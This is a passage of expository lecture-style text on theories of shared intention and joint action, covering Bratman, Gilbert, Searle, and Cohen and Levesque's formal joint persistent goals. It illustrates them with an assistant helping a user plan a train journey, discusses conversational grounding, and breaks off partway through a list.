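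Tom and Priya can have different reasons for the trip, just as politicians from rival parties can pass a law together even if each finds the other's motives unacceptable. But the encyclopedia suggests that the trip might no longer count as a shared activity if Tom is travelling with Priya only to control her.

### Sufficient conditions and their limits

According to *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action*, Bratman presented his conditions in 1992 as both necessary and sufficient, but by 1997 he allowed that shared intention "might be multiply realizable". He now claims only that the conditions are sufficient, so people may also act together in other ways. The lecture calls this a "strategy of sufficiency". Bratman wants to show that individual planning, applied to joint activities, can produce acting together without any fundamentally new kind of mental state, agent or obligation, and one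 set of sufficient conditions is enough to show that.

Because Bratman presents the five conditions as sufficient for shared intention, a critic has to find people who satisfy all five without sharing an intention, or show that one of the conditions already assumes what it is supposed to explain. People who act together without persistence interdependence, for example, are not a counterexample. Bratman also concludes that planning probably underlies human cooperation, but he offers this as an inference to the best explanation, which could turn out to be wrong.

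Ludwig agrees with the main claims of Bratman's 2014 book but thinks that Bratman includes more conditions than he needs. The members of a group on a desperate mission might have intentions that interlock in the right way, yet doubt that they will succeed and that the others will keep going. If they succeed anyway, they seem to have done it together intentionally. Ludwig concludes that interdependence and common knowledge may not be part of what makes an intention shared. He observes that the conditions would still be sufficient if they also required everyone to wear an orange hat, but he grants that interdependence and common knowledge are more relevant than hats because they make the intentions more stable.

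He also asks how much the sub-plans have to mesh. Sue and Jake agree to paint half a house each, starting on opposite sides and both working clockwise. They misunderstand each other slightly, and Jake starts further round than Sue expects. Their plans don't quite mesh, but they still paint the house together, and they seem to have done what they intended. This suggests they never intended their plans to mesh perfectly.

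But if partial mesh is enough, the account may count too many cases as shared intention. Ludwig imagines two mafiosi who each have orders to kidnap the other and take him to New York. Each knows that the other plans to lure him to a deserted lot and put him in the trunk of a car, and each is confident of winning. Their plans mesh perfectly until they reach the lot, yet they do not share an intention to go to New York.

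Ludwig does not settle how closely people must intend their plans to mesh. Bratman can exclude the mafiosi by requiring people to intend that their plans mesh in every detail. His conditions would then still be sufficient for shared intention, but many ordinary teams may not intend anything so exact.

### Intending what someone else will do

Velleman argues that because a decision settles a question, it is hard to see how two people could each intend that "we" do something. Suppose they are going to lift a heavy sofa. If one decides that they will lift it, she seems to have settled what her partner will do, and he has nothing left to decide. If she leaves his part up to him, she has not settled whether they will lift the sofa. Letting both of them settle it would take "more discretion than there is to go around". Each could decide only about their own end, but then they would have two separate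 intentions and a common goal.

Bratman replies that persistence interdependence gives each person enough control. Priya can be confident that if she intends the trip, Tom will intend it too, partly because she does, and that their intentions will lead to the trip. So she can regard herself as controlling whether they go, although Tom still makes up his own mind. He can reason the same way about her.

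The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to intending to work on a tan at the beach. A person can have this intention without controlling the weather, if they can reasonably predict that it will be sunny. Predicting a partner's action in a similar way is compatible with cooperation, even if treating a partner like the weather sounds strange. The prediction does not make the action any less voluntary, and people who know each other well make such predictions constantly.

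Velleman read Bratman's reply before his own article appeared, and added a footnote saying that Bratman had "successfully refuted" the objection. He still thought that "we" intentions moved the problem to a new place, but one where Bratman had shown how to solve it.

Velleman also offers his own solution, developed from an idea of Gilbert's, in which people come to share an intention through conversation. One person says "I'll go for a walk if you will", and the other replies "Then I will". Each has made a commitment that depends on the other's, and the reply satisfies both conditions. Together, their statements amount to an announcement that they will both go. Neither wants to have spoken falsely, so the announcement helps to make itself true. Velleman therefore treats the two statements as a single intention that literally belongs to both people.

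Some philosophers worry that such commitments don't settle whether the two people will walk, because if each will walk only if the other does, both can keep their word by staying at home. Velleman answers that each commitment depends on the other person's *willingness*, which both have expressed by the end of the exchange. His example is useful for thinking about partner models because the evidence for the shared intention is a pair of utterances that both people heard.

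### Complicated contents and ordinary minds

One objection to Bratman's account is that few people on their way to an airport think about interlocking intentions. Bratman replies that their conscious thought may be simply that they are going to Boston together, and that the rest can be implicit in how they are disposed to behave. For example, they keep track of each other's plans, and have an "oh darn it!" reaction when they realise they have failed to support the other's part.

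This makes the conditions easier to satisfy but harder to test. The main evidence that people have these implicit intentions is that they help each other and adjust their plans, which is also the behaviour the intentions are supposed to explain.

Elisabeth Pacherie's *Intentional joint agency* (2013) raises a related problem: young children appear to cooperate intentionally long before they master the reasoning about other minds that accounts of shared intention typically presuppose. She proposes a less demanding, "lite" notion of shared intention. Bratman can accept this, since he allows that different psychological mechanisms can serve the same function. His account would then describe one mature form of cooperation, and another theory would explain its earlier forms.

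### Searle's we-intentions

Searle doubted that anyone could build cooperation out of ordinary individual intentions. His main example targets a 1988 analysis by Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. On their view, a member of a group has the right kind of intention towards an activity if she:

1. intends to do her part in it;
2. believes that the conditions for its success obtain; and
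3. believes that the members of the group mutually believe this.

Searle imagines a graduating class at a business school who have all learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand. Each graduate intends to pursue his selfish interests, and thereby to do his part in helping humanity. They can have all the beliefs Tuomela and Miller require, but they do not act together. Searle thinks cooperation is missing. Tuomela and Miller could require each graduate to intend to do his part *in a shared activity*, but they would then be using the notion they set out to explain.

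Searle concludes that a *we-intention*, which a person might express as "we are pushing the car", is a basic attitude of individuals and cannot be broken down into intentions about what "I" will do.

The graduates are less of a problem for Bratman, because they need not intend that humanity benefit by way of each other's intentions, or be willing to adjust their plans to fit. They could even be willing to put each other out of business. Bratman can also avoid circularity by describing the joint activity in terms that do not imply cooperation. This works well for travelling and painting. It is harder to see how it would work for conversation, which he also lists as something people do together, because it is hard to describe two people as conversing without implying that they are cooperating.

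On Searle's own account, someone can have a we-intention while hallucinating a companion, or while the supposed helper is only leaning on the car to stretch his calves, so a we-intention in one person's head is not yet a shared intention. Even two people who have we-intentions for the same activity might disagree about how to do it and give no weight to each other's plans. According to the encyclopedia, Searle does not explain how their intentions have to be related. Interlocking and mesh are meant to explain this.

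### Gilbert's joint commitment

Marta and José are walking to the bank together when José suddenly stops. Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, observes that Marta is in a position to demand that he keep walking, and to rebuke him for stopping. It is not obvious that a bystander could do the same. Gilbert draws on cases like this for three criteria that she thinks an account must meet:

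- *Obligation*: people who are acting together owe it to each other to do their parts.
- *Concurrence*: without some special understanding, nobody can drop out blamelessly unless the others agree.
- *Disjunction*: people can have a collective goal that none of them has personally. Marta may be planning to start a quarrel halfway, and José to complain about his knee, but they are still walking to the bank together.

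The lecture adds that a collective goal can motivate people by itself. "We are storming the Bastille" is enough to explain why someone is rushing forward.

Personal intentions do not seem to meet these criteria, since people can change their own intentions whenever they like. Gilbert instead uses *joint commitment*. Two people act together when each acts to promote a goal in light of their joint commitment to endorse it "as a body". Between them, they are to act as much as possible like a single person who endorses the goal. They create the commitment by openly expressing their readiness for it, and normally they can only cancel it together. Because both of them made it, each has the standing to demand that the other comply.

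Gilbert allows for looser arrangements. For example, Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue, and they walk along together as they talk, on the understanding that they will do so for as long as it suits them both. Patty can therefore stop whenever she wants.

Bratman agrees that people who act together often have obligations to each other, but denies that they always do. He asks whether they have any if they are carrying out torture together, or if one has coerced or deceived the other into taking part. Two readers of Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended selfishness, might insist that they have no obligations to each other and still play in a string quartet. Their intentions and skills would explain how well they play together. When there are obligations, Bratman thinks they come from ordinary moral norms, such as the norm against letting people down after leading them to rely on you.

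Another of his examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, concerns a pillager and a lazy plunderer who are raiding a village together. The pillager is surely not entitled to more effort from his partner. Gilbert replies that the obligations she has in mind are not moral. The pillager has the standing to complain that his partner is slacking, even though looting is morally wrong.

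Gilbert and Bratman also disagree about Marta and José's secret plans. Gilbert holds that Marta and José still have a collective goal. Bratman answers that if both intend to stop, their intentions explain why the walk is about to break down, not why it was coordinated. Gilbert seems to want a theory that explains what people who act together can demand of each other, while Bratman seems to want one that explains how they coordinate.

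Gilbert has the stronger case on withdrawal. If Priya loses interest in Boston, Tom's intention will normally lapse too, and nothing in the five building blocks makes it wrong for her to change her mind. Tom can protect himself by getting her to promise, but then he is relying on the promise rather than on the shared intention.

Gilbert's theory also faces objections. She takes joint commitment as a basic notion, and some critics ask whether it explains the obligations or just redescribes them. Others suspect that the theory is circular, because expressing readiness to each other seems to be something that people already do together. Many find the restriction on withdrawal too strong. However, Smith (2015), in *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity*, questions whether Bratman's theory is simpler than Gilbert's, and sees one theoretical advantage in hers.

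### Whether one theory has to win

More recent work suggests that the theories may not compete directly. In *Three strategies for shared intention*, Butterfill (2025) observes that few if any attempts to refute a particular theory have won wide acceptance, and he distinguishes three approaches. Two people might literally share one intention, as siblings share a parent. They might be parts of a larger agent that has the intention. Or, as Bratman holds, the shared intention might consist of attitudes that each person has individually. Butterfill argues that each approach is needed for some cases, even when only two or three people are involved.

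He argues that people can "live out" a theory. Suppose two people become convinced, perhaps mistakenly, that they have a single intention to cook dinner. They think certain norms follow from this, and they try to live up to them. A theory on which the two have one intention between them then describes their perspective better than Bratman's does.

This may help to explain the disagreement with Gilbert. Marta and José treat each other as bound to continue, while Patty and Fred do not. But treating something as true does not always make it true, so Butterfill's argument shows only that people may organise their behaviour around the idea of a single intention, not that such an intention exists.

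### What the assistant would have to represent

Suppose that Ana and her assistant share an intention to arrange her journey to Leeds in time for the 14:00 meeting. For now, the assistant "intends" this only in the sense that it stores it as a goal and plans accordingly. Whether it can share an intention in the full sense is a separate question. On Bratman's account, its partner model would have to include:

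- Ana's intention that the two of them arrange the journey. This is different from her own intention to go to Leeds, which she could have without any help.
- How she expects the assistant's goal to contribute. If she is counting on it to find trains and leave the choice to her, it cannot simply buy a ticket and tell her afterwards.
- Her sub-plans and whether they mesh with its own. She plans to take the 9:10, while the assistant is looking at later trains. Neither has settled how she will get to the station.
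- Which changes on one side call for a response from the other. If the assistant finds a later train, Ana may want to reset her alarm. If she decides to see a friend first, it has to look for an earlier one.
- What her intention depends on. If the meeting moves online, she will probably drop the whole arrangement, and the assistant should stop looking.
- Which of these things are in the open. Ana can see from the conversation that the assistant is helping her, but not that it has started looking at later trains.

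Gilbert would add what each owes the other, and whether either may call off the arrangement alone.

Bratman's account easily explains why the assistant should tell Ana that the 9:10 is cancelled. She can still get to Leeds, so the assistant still has its goal, and it has to tell her if they are to choose another train. But suppose it discovers that she has no way to get to Leeds that day. Keeping the goal would then be irrational, and without the goal the assistant is no longer under pressure to tell her. Ordinary decency would still be a reason to tell her, but on Bratman's account that reason comes from outside the shared intention.

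## Cohen and Levesque's account of acting together

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, two computer scientists, define acting together in a way that includes a reason to tell a partner when a plan has failed. They first worked out when a single agent can drop a goal, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990). *On Acting Together*, which they wrote with Nunes the same year, extends the theory to pairs. They use "agent" for both people and robots.

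### One agent's commitments

The theory is written in a logic with symbols for attitudes and for time. BEL(x, p) means that agent x believes p, and GOAL(x, p) means that x has p as a goal. ◇p means that p is true now or will be at some point, and □p means that p is true from now on, so □¬p means that p will never be true. UNTIL(r, s) means that s stays true until r becomes true. An agent x has a *persistent goal* to achieve p, for a reason q, when

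$$\begin{aligned}\text{PGOAL}(x,p,q) \equiv\ & \text{BEL}(x,\neg p) \wedge \text{GOAL}(x,\Diamond p)\ \wedge \\ & \text{UNTIL}\big(\text{BEL}(x,p) \vee \text{BEL}(x,\Box\neg p) \vee \text{BEL}(x,\neg q),\ \text{GOAL}(x,\Diamond p)\big).\end{aligned}$$

For example, Ana has a persistent goal to have a train ticket because she has a meeting in Leeds. She believes she has no ticket yet and wants one. She will keep wanting one until she believes that she has it, that she can never get it, or that the meeting is off. Without the third condition, she would be what Levesque and colleagues call "fanatically" committed. Even with it, she cannot drop the goal just because something more important comes up, unless q, the condition her goal depends on, covers that. They acknowledge that a changing set of priorities would handle such conflicts better.

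An *intention* to do an action a is a persistent goal to have done a knowingly:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{INTEND}(x,a,q) &\equiv \text{PGOAL}\big(x,\ \text{DONE}(x,\ r?;a),\ q\big), \\ \text{where } r &= \text{UNTIL}\big(\text{DONE}(x,a),\ \text{BEL}(x,\text{DOING}(x,a))\big).\end{aligned}$$

The expression "r?;a" means that a happens with r true at the start, and r means that x believes throughout that x is doing a. So if Ana intends to ring a friend, she does not fulfil her intention by sitting on her phone and calling the friend by accident. But she can drop the intention if she only wanted the friend to know she was awake and the accidental call achieved that.

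The logic assumes that agents have perfect introspection, meaning they always know what they believe and want, and that their beliefs and goals are consistent, both among themselves and with each other. An agent who believes that a goal is impossible therefore cannot keep it, whereas a person can go on hoping for a train they know is cancelled. The agents' beliefs can still be false or incomplete, and the theory depends on this. *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language* (Smith and Cohen, 1996) treats such a framework as a specification of how agents should behave, so the agents themselves do not have to reason with the formulas.

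### Three objections to the individual theory

Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, try to repair three faults that the computer scientist Munindar Singh found in 1992.

In Cohen and Levesque's account, goals can come true without anyone acting on them. They assume that nobody keeps a persistent goal forever. A woman might have a persistent goal that her lost ring turns up, never come to think this impossible, and never be wrong when she believes she has it back. She has to drop the goal eventually, and she can only do so by believing that the ring has turned up. Since she is never wrong about this, the ring will turn up, even if she never looks for it. Creel and colleagues add the assumption that agents do not put off acting forever. This restores the link between commitment and action, but the link then depends on an extra assumption rather than following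 from what commitment is.

Singh also observed that, under the theory, agents cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. A persistent goal requires the agent to believe that the goal is not yet achieved, but someone who has just rung an alarm knows that she has just rung it. Creel and colleagues answer that people intend an action together with an outcome. She rings the alarm again to warn whoever is within earshot now, and a lumberjack intends each stroke of his axe to cut deeper than the last. The theory of joint action seems to have the same problem, because two people who have just sung a verse together also believe that they have just sung it.

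The third objection concerns people with several intentions at once. If Ana cooks dinner while doing the laundry, the original definition requires her to know in advance how she will fit the steps together. Creel and colleagues therefore distinguish a weak intention, which is a commitment to have done something, from a strong one, which also requires a definite plan that the agent believes is about to work. Ana can have several weak intentions and fill in the details as she goes, much as Bratman's planners do.

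The repaired theory still has two problems. Its agents believe every logical consequence of their beliefs, which no real agent does. They also intend, to some extent, the side effects they foresee, as if someone who intends to have a tooth filled must also intend the pain.

### The convoy

In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) contrast drivers in ordinary traffic, who are like the strangers on the pavement, with drivers who have decided to travel in convoy.

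*On Acting Together* gives the example of driver A, who is going to lead driver B until B knows the way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and they mutually believe that they have these intentions. Levesque and colleagues attribute roughly this model of joint intention to Tuomela and Miller, and to Grosz and Sidner.

The convoy can fail because of something one driver privately discovers. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has to give up his intention to lead B there, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding away. If B recognises his own neighbourhood, he has what he wanted and can pull over, regardless of what A thinks.

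It can also fail when neither driver has found out anything and both are considerate. When A makes a turn, B may wrongly conclude that A is lost and make other plans. When B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. Even if A would stop, B may not know this and may keep driving a failing car for fear of being misunderstood. As in the film example, the same doubt can arise at any level.

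Drivers in a real convoy expect more of each other. A signals when it is time to start, B signals when he knows the way, and until then A assumes that B is still following. Levesque and colleagues want this behaviour to follow from what it means to act together, without the drivers having to agree on each part of it.

### Building the joint persistent goal

The obvious approach is to treat the two drivers as a single agent. This means taking the definition of a persistent goal and replacing belief with mutual belief, MB, and the individual goal with a mutual one:

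$$\text{MG}(x,y,p) \equiv \text{MB}\big(x,y,\ \text{GOAL}(x,\Diamond p) \wedge \text{GOAL}(y,\Diamond p)\big).$$

In this first attempt at a definition, x and y have a joint persistent goal when they mutually believe that p is not yet true and have p as a mutual goal. They must also keep that goal until they mutually believe that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q no longer holds.

Levesque and colleagues credit the computer scientist Henry Kautz with noticing why this fails:

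1. x privately learns that p is impossible.
2. An agent's goals are consistent with its beliefs, so x no longer has p as a goal.
3. The mutual goal has therefore ended.
4. But y knows nothing about this, so x and y do not yet mutually believe that p is impossible.
5. The definition required the mutual goal to last until they did, so they never had a joint persistent goal in the first place.

The definition therefore works only for pairs in which neither agent can find out anything alone. Letting the agents stop as soon as they no longer mutually believed that p was achievable would not help, because any uncertainty would then end the agreement, as it did in the convoy.

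A single agent who finds a goal impossible knows, by introspection, that it has found this out. A pair has no such faculty, so the member who makes the discovery has to tell the other. Levesque and colleagues build this into the *weak goal*:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{WG}(x,y,p) \equiv\ & [\neg\text{BEL}(x,p) \wedge \text{GOAL}(x,\Diamond p)]\ \vee \\ & [\text{BEL}(x,p) \wedge \text{GOAL}(x,\Diamond\,\text{MB}(x,y,p))]\ \vee \\ & [\text{BEL}(x,\Box\neg p) \wedge \text{GOAL}(x,\Diamond\,\text{MB}(x,y,\Box\neg p))].\end{aligned}$$

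So x either still has the goal, or believes that p is achieved and wants this to be mutually believed, or believes that p is impossible and wants *that* to be mutually believed. In the final definition, the weak goals are what has to last:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{JPG}(x,y,p,q) \equiv\ & \text{MB}(x,y,\neg p) \wedge \text{MG}(x,y,p)\ \wedge \\ & \text{UNTIL}\big(\text{MB}(x,y,p) \vee \text{MB}(x,y,\Box\neg p) \vee \text{MB}(x,y,\neg q),\ \text{WMG}(x,y,p)\big),\end{aligned}$$

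where WMG(x, y, p) means that x and y mutually believe that each has the weak goal towards the other. At the start, each can count on the other to want p. After that, each can only count on the other either to want p or to be trying to report that it is settled.

The partners can also use the condition q to end their arrangement when they cannot agree. For example, they can specify that it ends on a certain date or if they reach a deadlock.

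### What follows from the definition

Levesque and colleagues prove that if two agents, x and y, have a joint persistent goal to achieve p, each also holds it as an individual persistent goal. At any later moment when x believes neither that p is achieved nor that it is impossible, the two agents cannot mutually believe either of these things, because mutual belief would include x's own belief. So x still has the weak goal, and x must want p itself, because the other two cases of a weak goal require x to believe that p is achieved or impossible. x therefore cannot drop the goal merely because y seems to have dropped it.

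They also prove that a private discovery creates a new commitment. If x comes to believe that p is impossible or has been achieved, the joint persistent goal ends at once, because x no longer wants p. But the weak goals have to last until there is mutual belief, so x now has a persistent goal to make that belief mutual. In the convoy, when B recognises the way home, he is committed to letting A know. Levesque and colleagues think this also explains why contracts usually specify something concrete to deliver, since the other party must be able to see that the work is done.

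These results assume, for simplicity, that agents who come to believe a goal is impossible never change their minds, and that partners can always reach mutual belief about it. The second assumption looks doubtful given the coordinated attack problem, in which unreliable messages never produce common knowledge. But mutual belief, unlike common knowledge, can be mistaken, so two people can reach it if both take for granted that their messages arrive.

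A *joint intention* also requires the partners to mutually believe, throughout the action, that they are doing it together. It does not imply that each intends to do their own part regardless of the other. Someone who has agreed to help lift a piano does not intend to lift one end alone, and may refuse to start if their partner cannot lift the other end.

Levesque and colleagues give two reasons why it is rational for an agent to keep working on a goal that its partner may already have found to be impossible. The partner is committed to letting the agent know, so the agent won't waste effort for long. And if everyone stopped at the first suspicion, few joint projects would survive. They compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each choose what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

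Partners can have a joint persistent goal only if they trust each other. If one party to a treaty is suspicious of the other's goals, or merely believes that the other thinks it is, they do not mutually believe that they share the goal, so by definition they have no joint persistent goal, even if both sincerely want the treaty to succeed.

### The assistant learns that the train is cancelled

Suppose now that Ana and the assistant agree on the 9:10 the evening before, and the assistant learns only afterwards that it is cancelled. Let p be the proposition that Ana travels on the 9:10, and q the proposition that she needs to be in Leeds for her meeting.

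| Moment | The assistant | Ana | Joint persistent goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| They settle on the 9:10 | Has p as a goal | Has p as a goal | Yes |
| The assistant learns of the cancellation | Believes p is impossible and has the goal of making this mutually believed | Still has p as a goal | No, but both still have weak goals |
| Ana reads the message and replies | Believes that both know p is impossible | Believes the same | No, and neither has to do anything more about p |

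In the middle row, the assistant's new commitment does not depend on whether there is another train. It would be the same if the whole line were closed for the day, a case where Bratman's account left a gap. The assistant's goal is for it and Ana to mutually believe that the train is cancelled, so if Ana does not answer its message, it should try again. But an agent drops a persistent goal once it *believes* it has achieved it, so the assistant will stop too soon if Ana says "oh, right" about the platform and it thinks she means the cancellation.

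In the original example, the assistant already knew the 9:10 was cancelled when Ana said she would take it. Her taking that train could not have been one of the assistant's goals, so the two never had a joint persistent goal concerning the 9:10. They had only the wider joint goal of getting her to Leeds by 14:00, and the assistant should correct her because her plan would defeat that goal. Bratman would explain the correction in much the same way.

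If Ana's meeting moves online, the definition gives an odd result. She now believes that q is false, but p is still possible, so only the first case of the weak goal can apply. She would have to keep wanting to take the 9:10 until she and the assistant mutually believed that the meeting had moved, and nothing would commit her to telling the assistant. Smith and Cohen's version of the weak goal has a fourth case, in which an agent who privately discovers that the reason no longer holds has the goal of making this mutually believed.

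### Why people say "okay"

In the 1980s, many computational theories of dialogue treated an utterance as a step in a plan that the hearer had to recognise. Cohen and Levesque (1994), in *Preliminaries to a Collaborative Model of Dialog*, object that such theories do not explain why hearers confirm that they have understood, ask for clarification, or even stay in the conversation. Recognising a speaker's plan does not by itself give the hearer a reason to act on it.

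Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Confirmations and Joint Action*, argue that two people who talk their way through a task jointly intend to accomplish it, and that this joint intention explains why they give confirmations. When one person finishes a step that the other cannot see, only she knows that part of the goal is achieved. She is therefore committed to making this mutually believed, and saying "okay" is an easy way to do so. An "uh-huh" in the middle of a step helps maintain the mutual belief that they are still working on it together. If she cannot tell which part the other person means, she cannot do her share and he does not know it, so she has a reason to ask. Levesque's companion paper, *Task-Oriented Dialogues As A Consequence Of Joint Activity*, applies the approach to requests for clarification, elaborations and words that mark time.

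Both papers try to explain the results of a recent experiment, probably the one that Oviatt and Cohen describe in *The Effects of Interaction on Spoken Discourse* (1989). In that experiment, experts taught novices to assemble a hydraulic water pump. Five pairs spoke by telephone, five experts recorded their instructions on audiotape, and five pairs typed to each other. The telephone pairs spent 18 per cent of their talk asking for and giving confirmations, one every 5.6 seconds. One expert paused after mentioning "the hole on the side of that tube", and the novice said "Yeah" before hearing which hole it was. The expert then added that it was the one nearest the top, and the novice said "Okay."

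The experts on tape could not tell when they had said enough. They often kept describing a part after explaining where to put it, and they repeated themselves more than the experts on the telephone. Both groups of experts used about the same number of words, but the novices with taped instructions took longer to build the pump, and those whose experts elaborated most tended to be the slowest.

These results fit the theory but do not show that it is right. Each condition had only five pairs. The tape also removed both questions and confirmations, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A theory that listeners are simply helpful would also predict plenty of confirmations, and the definition of a joint persistent goal does not explain why confirmations came every few seconds instead of once per step.

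Walker, in *Redundancy in Collaborative Dialogue*, finds that speakers in problem-solving dialogues often do not say whether they accept what they have heard, so their partners have to infer it from what the speakers say next. This is compatible with the theory, which requires mutual belief rather than any particular words. But the theory does not predict when people will say "okay".

Bangerter and Clark (2003), in *Navigating joint projects with dialogue*, explain in more detail which word people choose. They argue that people use "okay" and "all right" to enter and leave parts of a joint project, and "uh-huh" and "yeah" to continue within a part. This broadly fits the difference between reporting that a step is finished and confirming that it is still under way.

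A request followed by an "okay" can also create a joint persistent goal that the requested task be done. Smith and Cohen prove that it does so if the agents mutually know that the exchange took place. A refusal releases the requester. Once the other agent has done the task and convinced the requester of this, both can stop trying to get it done. They must still make it mutually believed that the task is done, which gives the requester a reason to say "got it". The proofs assume that agents are sincere, so they do not apply to someone who says "okay" just to end the conversation.

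Cohen and Levesque suggest that dialogue itself may be a joint activity in which people are committed to understanding each other, even if they have no other task. They expect this idea to be hard to formalise, and think it would force them to give up their "simplistic analyses" of literal meaning and of the propositions that utterances express.

### Two generals who never share a belief

A joint persistent goal, by definition, requires mutual belief from the beginning. Friedenberg and Halpern (2023), in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, deny that people need mutual belief, which they call "common belief", to act jointly. Halpern is the computer scientist who analysed the coordinated attack with Moses.

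In their example, General Y finds an enemy camp that she is too weak to defeat alone. She knows that General Z will pass the camp at noon the next day, but she has to move on before then. As her training recommends, she sets traps to block the enemy's retreat and leaves a soldier behind to tell Z about them. At 11:30 the next morning, she receives a false report that Z has been captured and concludes that the plan has failed. At noon Z arrives, hears about the traps and attacks. The enemy retreats into the traps and is defeated.

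Y and Z seem to have defeated the enemy jointly. But until noon Z did not know that there was an enemy, and from 11:30 Y believed that Z would never come. They never had a common belief about what they were doing.

Friedenberg and Halpern argue that the beliefs that matter are those each agent holds while acting. When Y set the traps, she believed that Z would attack and that, when he did, he would believe she had set them. When Z attacked, he believed that Y had set the traps and had expected him to attack. She later lost hope, but this makes no difference because she had already done her part.

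They call this *action-stamped common belief*. Let $E^a_G\psi$ mean that every member of the group G believes ψ whenever that member is acting towards the group's plan. Then ψ is action-stamped common belief in G when

$$C^a_G\psi \equiv E^a_G\psi \wedge E^a_G E^a_G\psi \wedge E^a_G E^a_G E^a_G\psi \wedge \cdots$$

The list of beliefs is as endless as in ordinary common belief, but people do not have to hold them all at the same time, and one person's beliefs can be tied to more than one moment. In a second version of the story, Y sets traps to the south and later to the west, and she needs the right beliefs on both occasions.

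Friedenberg and Halpern contrast the generals with two incompetent crooks, Jasper and Horace, who independently decide to rob the same bank on the same day. Each knows how to disable only half of the security system, and by luck they know different halves. They both get away with the money without learning of each other. This is not joint behaviour, because neither acted believing that the other would do his part.

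The paper therefore takes joint behaviour to require that anyone who acts towards the plan believes that everyone will do their part when they are supposed to. This requirement holds in every situation in the model if and only if it is action-stamped common belief that everyone will do their part. The requirement leads to common belief because, in every situation Y considers possible when she acts, Z believes when he acts that everyone will do their part. So she believes that he will believe it, and the same step can be repeated without end. The requirement is demanding because it has to hold in all the situations the generals consider possible, not only the one they are in.

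The difference could matter for machines. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine rescuers who enter a collapsed building to prepare the roof for a robot that will remove it piece by piece. The rescuers expect the robot within three hours, but it takes eight. If the robot requires common belief, it would not start, because it would have to allow that the rescuers may have given up on it, and everyone would have to wait a week for heavier machinery. If it requires action-stamped common belief, it could start as long as it believed that the rescuers expected it when they did their part.

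People who have to act at the same instant still need common belief, so the coordinated attack result holds. But Ana and her assistant seldom need to act simultaneously. If the assistant reserves a seat overnight and Ana pays for it in the morning, each only has to believe, when acting, that the other has done or will do their part.

The generals never have a joint persistent goal, so Cohen and Levesque would have to say either that they do not act together or that the definition is too strict. As a general account, it does seem too strict. But a joint persistent goal would commit Y to warning Z if she learned on the march that a flood had washed her traps away, whereas action-stamped common belief would not. It would still be true that both generals did their parts, and her beliefs about the plan might give her no reason to warn him. Friedenberg and Halpern deliberately leave intentions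 aside, and a theory could perhaps combine weak goals with their less demanding kind of belief.

### Comparison with Bratman

Cohen and Levesque, like Bratman, try to explain acting together in terms of the attitudes of individuals. Their account differs from his mainly in what the partners must mutually believe, what ends their commitment, and whether they have to tell each other when it ends.

Bratman's recent version requires only that the relevant intentions be largely out in the open. Cohen and Levesque require mutual belief at the start about the goal and who has it, throughout about the weak goals, and again at the end, because only mutual belief releases the partners. If Lederman's scepticism about common knowledge extends to mutual belief, then nobody has ever had a joint persistent goal. Cohen and Levesque could reply that they are specifying ideal agents, but they would then have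 to explain what ordinary teams have instead.

In other respects, Bratman requires more. If Tom and Priya have a joint persistent goal that the house be painted, he may be planning to paint it green and she to paint it purple, without either intending that their sub-plans mesh. A joint *intention* to paint it would help somewhat, because neither would then deliberately make the other's part impossible. The weak-goal requirement does exclude Ludwig's mafiosi, though. If one of them found that he could not get to New York, he would not have the goal of telling the other, so they never had a joint persistent goal.

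On Bratman's account, a shared intention can end just because one person loses interest. A joint persistent goal cannot end that way unless the partners made that interest part of q. Priya would have to keep wanting the trip to Boston until she and Tom mutually believed that it had happened, that it could not happen, or that the reason for it no longer held. Gilbert also holds that nobody can simply withdraw, but she requires the others to agree, while Cohen and Levesque require only that the partners reach one of these mutual beliefs.

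Bratman's travellers have to tell each other things only when that helps the trip, whereas Cohen and Levesque's partners are committed to telling each other even when the trip is off. This is the clearest advantage of their account, and it fits how people react when someone they were working with disappears without explanation.

However, the definition describes what the partners will go on wanting, not what they owe each other, so it does not quite give them a duty to tell. If the assistant silently stopped looking for trains because it had switched to another task, then by this definition it never had a joint persistent goal with Ana, just as Kautz's argument showed for the first definition. Cohen and Levesque therefore cannot describe someone who had a joint commitment and broke it. Gilbert's theory can, because a joint commitment in her sense still binds a person who violates it.

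## How conversation makes information shared

Cohen and Levesque's partners need mutual belief both to begin a joint project and to end it, and usually they can establish it only by talking. Saying something is not enough to make it mutually believed. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, imagine Ann telling Bob "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may be distracted and hear nothing, mishear it as "She's sleeping", think Ann means Diane, or think Connie is leaving her husband. In each case Ann and Bob now have different beliefs about what they share, and whatever they say next may make those beliefs differ more.

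Clark and Schaefer think people in a conversation look for positive evidence that the other person has understood them. *Grounding* is the process of getting that evidence. Many theories of discourse assume instead that an utterance's content becomes common ground automatically, and a few assume that it does so unless there is a sign of trouble.

### Presentation and acceptance

Clark and Schaefer call a unit of conversation a *contribution* and divide it into two phases. In the presentation phase, a speaker offers an utterance for the partner to consider. In the acceptance phase, the partner gives evidence of having understood it. The contribution is complete when the two mutually believe that the partner has understood what the speaker meant well enough for current purposes. The standard for understanding varies, so someone taking down a telephone number may repeat every digit, while someone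 listening to an anecdote need only nod.

In a recorded exchange that Clark and Brennan analyse, Roger asks Nina whether she and her husband "have a j– car". Nina pauses and asks "Have a car?", Roger says "Yeah", and Nina answers "No." Nina can add the question to their common ground once she hears "Yeah", because that confirms what Roger asked. Roger can't add it until Nina answers, because before then he has no evidence that his "Yeah" cleared up the problem.

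Even an answer may not show that the question was understood. Clark and Schaefer take their examples from the London-Lund corpus, a collection of secretly recorded British conversations. In one, a speaker asks who "evaluates the property", and the other person names the building society's surveyor. The first speaker objects that he meant who decides the asking price. Because the asker can still reject an answer as a sign of misunderstanding, people can tell only in retrospect when a question became shared.

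### Evidence for and against understanding

Clark and Schaefer list five kinds of positive evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest:

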